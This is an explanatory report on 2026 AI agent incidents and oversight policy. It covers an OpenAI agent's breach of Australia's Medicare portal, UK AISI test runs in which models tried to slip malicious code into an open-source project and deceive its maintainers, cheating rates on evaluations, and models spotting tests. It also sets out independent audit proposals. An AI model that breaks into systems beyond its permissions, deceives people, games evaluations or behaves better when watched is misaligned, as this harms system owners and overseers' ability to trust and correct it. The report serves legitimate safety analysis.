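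It is less clear whether the model retrieved credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to computer systems. OpenAI first told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Less than three weeks later, in its apology, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or may have used the word differently. The difference matters because the agency would need to replace any stolen credentials before someone used them elsewhere.

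The apology also covered three other public bodies. OpenAI's models retrieved technical settings and logs from a crime statistics office in New South Wales, and used an exposed access key to get settings and aggregate survey results from Victoria's health department. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, they got only material that appears to have been public. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI had not considered the institute's case serious enough to disclose, because it "seemed consistent with public access". But the models had also tried to get past the institute's access controls, which is as strong a warning about the models as a successful attempt would have been, even though the failed attempt did the institute little harm.

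### From access to disclosure

Most of what is known about the timing comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23. This section uses Australian dates, so its date for the access differs from the June 18 given by Hall, who was writing in the United States.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
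| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a general mailbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw; the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |
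| September 24 | Albanese announces it in New York, where it is still September 23 | 97 |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) gives the date of the report to the cyber centre. Of the 88 days before that report, up to 54 passed before OpenAI noticed the incident, 29 while it investigated and five inside Services Australia. A legal deadline for reporting would shorten the 29 days, but it would not shorten the 54 if it ran from discovery.

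OpenAI noticed the breach in August only because the Hugging Face break-in in July had prompted it to review billions of training and evaluation runs. Services Australia had not noticed it. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have stayed undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated", which reflects poorly on both the portal's security and OpenAI's model.

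OpenAI says it waited 29 days because it wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. Investigating first can prevent false alarms, but in this case it meant that the people responsible for a government server could not close a way in that OpenAI already knew about, because they were unaware of it. Even after the wait, the email did not mention the credentials that OpenAI later listed. Kwon conceded that it is better to notify people with partial information, and he attributed the mistake to the "novelty" of the situation.

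That excuse is weak, because the Hugging Face break-in had already happened when OpenAI found the Medicare case. Fortune reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

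Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it had notified the government was unacceptable. The second complaint needs some qualification, because OpenAI used a mailbox that Services Australia had set up for the public to report security problems. An outside researcher who had found a flaw would have been right to use it. But OpenAI was reporting that its own software had broken in, and its email began as a notice about a "security vulnerability", so it is understandable that the agency's staff took several days to treat it as anything more.

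### Deployment without a release

Companies also deploy AI internally, using a system themselves before they release it or without ever releasing it. Albanese described the Medicare case as this kind of use, saying OpenAI's research team had been using the agent for research on the internet. But according to OpenAI, the question about skin medicines was an exercise. OpenAI is better placed to know than he is, so probably nobody at the company needed the answer for their work.

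For safety purposes, the incident still counts as deployment because the agent was working on the open internet, on computers whose owners had not agreed to take part. If a model misbehaves in a sealed test environment, the developer learns from it and no outsider is affected. OpenAI's agent had access to live websites, so its mistake affected Services Australia just as it would have if a customer had been running the agent.

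The usual checks on internal models come too late or not at all. Outside testers examined GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI was about to sell it, but the model in the Medicare case was experimental and internal, and OpenAI ran it without the full safeguards of its public products.

OpenAI has published little else about the model. In its apology, the company did not name the model or describe its permissions, though the agent could evidently browse live sites and run commands on a server it had entered. OpenAI's monitoring in June did not alert anyone in time to stop the agent.

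On July 24, before anyone in the Australian government knew about the breach, the Australian Signals Directorate published advice on monitoring agents. The directorate recommended alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a way to halt an agent partway through a task. In June, OpenAI either had no such alert or had one that did not work on this agent.

### Could a test have found the fault?

Requiring an independent assessment before every training run would be unworkable, because a model changes throughout training and developers run evaluations partly to discover this kind of behaviour. An assessment could also easily miss such behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, one run in ten million ends in unauthorised access. A billion runs would then produce about 100 break-ins, but an assessor who tried 1,000 runs would have a 0.01% chance of seeing any. By the rule used for Utah's clean record, an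 assessor would need 30 million runs without a break-in to show that the rate was below one in ten million.

An assessor could improve those odds by choosing tasks likely to provoke the fault. In the Medicare case, the agent needed a figure it could not find in public, and a poorly protected website seemed likely to have it. An assessor would learn much more about the model from a few hundred simulated tasks like this than from a million easy ones.

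Containment is more reliable because it doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives its models saved copies of web pages instead. An agent can't break into a saved copy, so this would have protected the Medicare portal as long as the block held. A model trained on saved pages presumably gets less practice with live ones, but many research questions don't need a live page.

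OpenAI also stated that its current monitoring would have detected the agent's activity and paged staff for an urgent review. Outsiders could check this without access to any government system by replaying the records of the June run, along with harmless runs and new variations, and counting how often the monitors raise an alarm. OpenAI has not reported any such check.

### What outsiders found

The research lab Transluce did some of the only independent investigation. It came across data on the open web about AI agents' activity on US government websites. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that Transluce found agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack of a Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found unexpected activity on other federal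 and state sites, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

Transluce's work is useful because it did not depend on OpenAI's permission. But its difficulty with attribution shows why outsiders also need the developer's records of which model did what, and when. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of these records with the help of its own models, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations, though it also notifies organisations where there was no security incident.

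Security specialists drew different lessons from the case. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security was most concerned by how long OpenAI and the Australian government took to detect the agent. He warned that if such a well-resourced lab can't see what its agents are doing in real time, other companies should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, argued that developers should strongly isolate agents rather than rely on them to contain themselves. Both men work for security companies and may gain from such advice, but OpenAI's repairs closely matched it.

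Two academics quoted by Hall focused more on responsibility. Rajesh Veeraraghavan of Georgetown University thought OpenAI should be held responsible even if its intent was unclear, but also called the case a warning for governments to improve their security. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania saw communication problems "at best", but expected Australia and OpenAI to work things out because Australia wants the company there.

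### Australia's review

Albanese ordered an urgent review when he announced the breach. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran it with several other bodies, including the Australian Signals Directorate and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review was not independent, because some of the reviewers were examining their own agencies' conduct.

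On November 10 the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. PM&C has since published the report as *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but the company's cooperation since then constructive.

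The reviewers also criticised the government, finding that its procedures work for malicious attacks but are "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early. This fits the tabled emails, in which technical staff spent days confirming an ordinary-looking flaw while nobody told the country's AI Safety Institute. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, told reporters that the report showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". At least for this portal, that is hard to reconcile with a breach that went unnoticed for 83 days.

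### Police and legislation

In September, Albanese promised legal consequences and sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November a reporter asked Albanese whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. It is unclear whether the government made a referral.

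The reviewers suggested closing any such gap with a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if an AI model it had developed caused harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in, but courts would have to decide which steps were reasonable. Blocking live internet access would be a strong candidate, since OpenAI was able to do it within weeks or months of the Hugging Face incident.

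The government plans to introduce national AI standards legislation in 2027 that will include mandatory safety and security rules. The review recommended only that the government "consider" requiring companies to report within a set time. Ministers went further, announcing a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government quickly, breaching their safety obligations or refusing independent checks of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

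The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would do the independent checks. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, asked where the government would find people able to do this work. The government also wants AI companies to do more research and training in Australia, partly because the reviewers believe this would give it more leverage over them. Because the institute is inside the industry department, it may come under pressure from both this aim and the aim of checking AI systems independently.

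Ministers have not said whether the law's checks would apply to models that a company uses only internally, which is the most important detail for a case like this one. Checks limited to models on sale would exempt an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. If the checks cover internal models, the institute will have to work out how to inspect a system that is probably in another country and changes with every training run.

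## The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 testing incident

In late July 2026, models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing for hacking skills targeted people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI has been testing unreleased models since at least February 2024 and does not gain from their approval, but a test can itself cause harm. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which may soon have to check models independently, agreed in May 2026 to work more closely with AISI.

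### Why AISI left the internet open

AISI wants to know the most that a model could do for an attacker. If a developer's filters make a model refuse to attack a network, AISI can't tell whether the model is capable of it. Filters can also fail, and some approved customers get versions that refuse less. Developers therefore let AISI switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. AISI also gave its test agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes both choices as common practice in tests of frontier models.

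*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful attack in a test shows the least a model can do. A failure is harder to interpret. A model might fail only because it lacked a tool that any criminal can download, so a bank would be wrong to take comfort from the result. AISI has found that the limits testers set on computing power also change how capable a model appears.

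### Three days in July

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised. The worst were attempts to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainers.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

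AISI found no real-world harm. It gives much of the credit for this to people outside the institute, including a project maintainer who refused to accept the code and had never agreed to take part in a test. It also concedes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

AISI published its account on August 4, a week after the alert, and had already told GitHub, the code-sharing platform where much of the incident happened. OpenAI waited much longer to tell anyone in Australia about the Medicare break-in. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, since it sells no models and had to admit its own mistakes. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert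 Bruce Schneier called AISI "a good group" and said its lessons were sound.

### Whose fault was it?

The agents were trying to finish a very hard task, which AISI had made harder. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the test. No one had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. The mistake explains only part of what happened, because some agents went beyond the test even when their instructions were correct.

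AISI also had a warning. On July 21, four days before the first of these actions, it published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which describes an earlier test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model in that test used an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI strengthened those systems, but in the July comparison it again combined faulty instructions with an open internet connection. It had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models and now admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". An outside reviewer of the test plan might have questioned that judgment, but AISI's account mentions no such review.

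The models also deserve much of the blame. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), who all work at AISI, replayed the most serious run in a simulation with no internet connection. They added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 such additions, although it usually answered correctly when asked directly whether the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit note not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A clear prohibition in July would therefore probably have helped a great deal, but AISI could not have relied on it.

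Other testers had made similar mistakes. OpenAI had already disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which also began in a cyber evaluation. Anthropic disclosed three cases on July 30 and later a fourth, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In these cases, Claude models got into outside organisations' systems from tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The same testing partner had built all four tests. Anthropic named it in July as Irregular, which later assessed GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI.

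### What 10 runs in 122 mean

Agents went out of bounds in about 8% of the runs (10 ÷ 122), but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs affected, and the other figures come from AISI or are calculated from its totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
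|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

These percentages don't estimate how often a commercial product would do the same, because ordinary users get the models with their filters on and few of them ask for a nearly impossible hacking task.

The figures are unreliable even for describing how the models behave under AISI's conditions. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so misconduct in one run could make it more likely in later runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The absence of misconduct by the other five models is also weak evidence that they would not misbehave. If they shared the 44 runs about equally, each had roughly nine, and a model that misbehaves in 28% of runs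 has about a 5% chance of completing nine without misconduct (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). In the later simulations, six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues replayed often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

The July runs are more like developers' internal use of models, as in the Medicare case. But OpenAI's agent in that case was looking for a statistic, so the 8% figure can't be applied to that kind of work either.

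### Cheating in tests

AISI's July 21 study had a broader subject than attacks on outsiders. It defined cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives the rates, each from 475 runs of AISI's cyber tests:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
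| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these as minimum rates because the automated monitor for cheating may have missed some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. When AISI asked the models about their actions, the models described them as wrong less than half the time, so an assessor can't rely only on asking the model.

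Cheating matters to anyone who relies on a test score, because a model that finds the answer online has not shown that it can break into anything. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured the effect of cheating across 22 models and 23 security tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without cheating, so the raw score overstated their skill by a factor of about 1.6. Increasingly stern instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

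AISI's staff read the records of its runs by hand before publishing a capability result. They know of no cheat that this review has missed, though they can't know about one they failed to notice. The review is a valuable precaution, but it takes time that a tester may not have in the days before a launch. Cheating can also spoil an assessment altogether. According to AISI, it significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

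Tests can also make a model look safer than it is, if the model realises it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it more often recognised that its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour.

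On September 28, AISI did report results from another set of simulations, in which Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI had released Astra 25 days earlier. In OpenAI's own test of attacks on surrounding systems, by contrast, Astra had done far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different situations, so both results may be correct. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have been much more reassured, which is a good reason to keep using outside testers despite what happened in July.

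### Attacks on assessors

A good assessment needs deep access, sometimes to unreleased models or versions without safeguards, and criminals want that access too. On August 31, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had targeted it twice that year.

In March, someone stole a METR key to publicly available models and used it for three weeks, spending about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR's staff didn't notice at first, partly because their own work uses models so heavily. In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally put some sensitive model data in a database that outsiders could reach through a software bug. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. METR believes the attackers never got the data.

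A stolen key to a public model mostly costs money, but a key to a model without safeguards could give a criminal the abilities that AISI switches the filters off to measure. METR keeps keys to models without safeguards behind stricter barriers and found no sign that anyone had reached them. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and brought in the security firm Calif to carry out test attacks on them.

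METR's first scan of its own evaluations also found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Before publishing its security report, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor changes to the wording. Partners normally do this as a courtesy, but an assessor reporting on its own failings would look more independent if it didn't.

### Who reviews the reviewer

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and was ready to resume most of its work (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). Staff now have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

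OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause, which may have prevented AISI from testing the model's hacking skills before the launch, though it is unclear whether AISI would otherwise have done so. AISI's access to new models was also in doubt because the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with AISI before release, a request it reversed in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). There is no sign that the request was related to the July incident, but it made much of AISI's early testing dependent on a foreign government's decisions.

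AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident, and by November it was sharing the records with METR. No outcome appears to have been published by early December. METR has relevant experience, since two of its staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face agents for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). However, The Decoder notes that METR works with AISI and has run pilot projects with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is not a complete outsider. Few organisations have the skills for such a review, and most of those that do probably know one another well.

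The public accounts so far come from AISI and Anthropic, which compared findings as they worked and both had reputations to protect. AISI's follow-up is frank about Mythos 5, but it deliberately covers only the model's conduct, not AISI's own choices. METR's review will be most useful if it examines those choices, including why an open connection remained in place after the warning AISI published in July.

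### How contained a test should be

Since October, AISI has held that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves (AISI, 2026). The objection is that a contained model can't do everything a real attacker would, so a developer or government may conclude that the model is safer than it is. This is a serious concern for a test meant to find the worst case.

But an agent can get much of what it needs from the internet without a live connection. AISI could keep local copies of common hacking tools and manuals, much as OpenAI now gives its research agents saved web pages. Containment can also make scores more accurate by stopping models from looking up published solutions. AISI has still found alarming abilities under its tighter controls. GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest range in November, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

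AISI could also estimate how much containment lowers a model's measured performance by running older, weaker models on the same range with and without a closely supervised internet connection. If they succeeded in 50% of runs with it and 40% without (invented figures), AISI would know roughly how much to allow for when it tests a newer model offline. This would be only a rough guide, because the gap might be larger for a model that makes better use of the internet. It would still be a better basis for a decision than giving the most capable models internet access to find out.

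Containment is a bigger problem for tests of conduct, because a model that detects a simulated victim may behave differently towards a real one. AISI is working on more realistic simulations. Until these improve, Järviniemi and colleagues advise assessors to take misconduct seriously even when a model's output expresses a belief that the situation is simulated. In July, Mythos 5's output expressed that belief about a real maintainer.

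## Proposals for independent audits of AI developers

AISI tests what a model can do and how it behaves, but it doesn't check how the developer decides what to release, which models its staff run internally or how well it protects its files from theft. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits that would cover all of this. Outside assessment of developers is still mostly voluntary in the United States, although Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest ones from 2028.

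Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, co-founded the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes its goal as making outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". Several of his co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits or profit from them, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. The AI Underwriting Company also helps fund AVERI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage and his co-authors know the field well, but many of them would benefit if developers adopted their proposal.

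### What the auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". An audit that only verified claims would be too easy to pass, because a company could limit its claims to having thought about safety before a launch.

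The audit standards would come from the law, industry practice and the company's own policies. This is a weak point because there are no agreed, detailed criteria for frontier AI yet. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework while applying it to GPT-6 Astra, so an auditor who used only that framework could have found the company fully compliant with rules it had just changed.

The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one product and still be wrong about the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

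- **A riskier model runs elsewhere.** The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release.
- **The product changes after the audit.** A new tool or a looser filter can make a product more dangerous even if the model stays the same.
- **Safe parts combine into an unsafe whole.** A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when other software lets it take a long series of actions.
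- **The product is secure but the model's files are not.** A thief who copied the files could run the model without its safeguards.

Auditors would examine a company's models, computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware records are useful because training a large model takes a lot of computing power, and unexplained use may point to an undisclosed model.

The history of other industries is both encouraging and cautionary. The United States did not require drug makers to get approval before selling a medicine until after a toxic product killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation leaders, by contrast, campaigned for the federal safety law of 1926 because they thought air travel could not reach its commercial potential without it. Careful companies also have a reason to want careless rivals audited, because one company's failure can damage trust in the others. After a Chinese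 producer sold contaminated baby formula in 2008, consumers distrusted Chinese milk in general for at least a decade.

Financial auditors show that outsiders can read a company's confidential records and publish an opinion on them. But the public often believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. AI auditors would also have less reliable methods than accountants, because the science of testing AI is young. For example, researchers who gave chatbots the same medical emergencies got very different results when they changed the format of the answer.

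### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much an audit leaves unchecked. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, its chain of thought and some internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
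| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, incident records and staff across the company | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
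| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus hardware and short-notice inspections | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, does some red teaming and interviews key staff. In the proposal's example, an auditor reports after three weeks that it found no evidence the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would probably notice a safeguard that failed immediately, but could miss an ability that takes skill to bring out. Staff could also ignore a written policy without the auditor finding out. AAL-1 shares some of the weakness of Ontario's attestations, although it does have an outsider test the system.

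An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that customers get the same model the auditor examined. The auditor also reads internal records to see whether managers followed their release rules. For GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, such an auditor could have reported how far the model fell short and how narrowly earlier models had passed. An AAL-2 audit might also have helped in the Medicare case. The break-in would not have appeared in OpenAI's incident records during the weeks before the company noticed it, but an auditor could have asked which internal agents had live internet access and who was watching them.

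At AAL-3, auditors follow training runs and releases in real time and can investigate any concerns. They also account for the company's computing power, so that it can't easily hide a major training run. Someone other than the company must pay for the audits, and the company's certification lapses when something important changes.

AAL-4 applies when the auditor must assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The paper borrows this approach from arms control and says that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

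They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group could be defined as companies that, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. In January they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026. They thought AAL-3 could possibly follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They leave open who should eventually need the two highest levels.

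Cost is a weak objection to audits of the largest developers. OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for incidents like the Medicare break-in, and an entire AAL-1 audit costs about as much as one day of that search. A small start-up, however, might abandon a product because it could not afford an audit.

### Where today's tests fall on the scale

Brundage and colleagues call Level 1 (AAL-1) "the peak of current practices", well above the customer-level access that most outside evaluators had. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) is too generous to most of the outside evaluations that AI companies already use when it likens them to AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read the unredacted report,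 so it could tell the public whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

AISI's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra was narrower than an AAL-1 audit because it measured one kind of ability and did not examine how OpenAI decided to release the model.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, proposes a more modest role for outsiders. Its 2025 report describes a process in which a company's staff first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate. The Forum says outsiders can contribute at either stage by confirming findings, adding expertise and bringing methods that don't depend on the company's. These contributions are useful, but the process starts from the company's own assessment, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen an inquiry when they find something worrying.

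### Rules for the evaluator

Evaluators have also begun to set conditions for their work. METR, AVERI, RAND, Transluce and four other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its first standard is AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's minimum conditions. Evaluators need to be able to ask the model any question, and ideally to see its inner workings. They also need enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the scope, the methods and how they present the results. Their pay must not depend on the findings, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

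AEF-1 applies to single evaluations, so a company could meet it for one model and deny outsiders access to everything else. It does help readers recognise a poor evaluation, because they can ask who did it, what access the evaluator had and whether the developer restricted publication. Developers usually keep these terms confidential, although OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release testing.

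METR tried a broader assessment in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge, and concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four, which none of them could veto. Some of METR's earlier contracts had required it to submit reports for approval.

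In METR's pilot, a company could leave without any public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information. Suppose ten companies join an assessment, three of them are heading for a bad report, and two of those three leave. Readers would see eight companies, only one of which did badly (12.5%), when the true share was 30%. Readers of the pilot's results know that four companies stayed to the end, but the rules did not guarantee that they would hear about any that left.

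The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR says its need for good relationships with developers influenced these choices. This admission makes the report more credible, but it also shows how much an assessor may give up when every participant is free to leave.

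The pilot falls somewhere between the first two levels of the AAL scale. It covered whole companies, as an AAL-2 audit would, but its assessment window lasted only four weeks and it relied heavily on information that the companies chose to provide. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### Who pays, and who chooses

An auditor who gets the same fee for any result may still want next year's contract, so Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client. Other professions often consider a client too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. If all its clients paid equally, an audit firm would need at least ten clients to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. That would be hard for a firm that audited only frontier developers, because there are so few.

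Alternatively, someone other than the audited company could pay for the audit. Insurers are promising because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, although they may care less about harms that never lead to a claim. Regulators could also run a fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy. In the Tech Policy Press plan for a common fund, the Frontier Model Forum's founding members would make the first payments. Such a fund would stop a company from punishing its own auditor, but the companies could still jointly cut off a strict auditor's funding if they decided who got the money. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these funding models because there is little evidence on how well they work.

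Outside funding does not make evaluators fully independent of AI developers, because a developer can still influence them through its power to withhold its next model. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which would pay for roughly 70 audits at the lowest estimate for AAL-2. In its pilot, however, it had relied on developers' goodwill for access.

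Developers might also look for a lenient auditor. Suppose a company should fail its audit, but each of five auditors has an independent 30% chance of passing it. Its chance of passing is 30% if it must accept an assigned auditor, but 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if it can try all five in private and publish the best result.

Standard contracts and an official body that supervises the auditors would make this harder. Brundage and colleagues want the body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. It could repeat some audits and withdraw the accreditation of firms that did poor work. A public register that listed every audit when it began would also help, because readers could see when a company had dropped an auditor or left an assessment.

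Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, and that tensions over publishing findings have already emerged. American regulators place their own inspectors inside large banks and nuclear power plants, whereas an AI company that chooses its evaluators can decide not to invite them back.

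### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated at the end of 2025 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Whether that is enough depends on the level of assurance. Suppose ten developers each need one AAL-2 audit a year, and each audit takes ten people four months. The work would occupy about 33 people full time. If an AAL-3 audit needed 30 people at each company all year, the same ten developers would need 300, which could be everyone in the field. Brundage and colleagues also think auditors could soon cover most developers at the lower levels but not at the highest.

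Under the proposal, academics would be recruited for audits, and specialist firms could work under a lead auditor. Because many experts own shares in AI companies, only lead auditors would be barred from holding shares in the company they audit. Other team members could take part if they disclosed theirs. The proposal also includes legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, because small audit firms might otherwise avoid the most dangerous systems for fear of lawsuits.

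Under one proposal, private firms would do most of the auditing, on the grounds that governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology. The government-run AISI is a counterexample. By the proposal's own figures, it had more than 100 technical staff, while METR had between 21 and 50 employees. A stronger argument for private auditors is that they would spread power over AI among more institutions.

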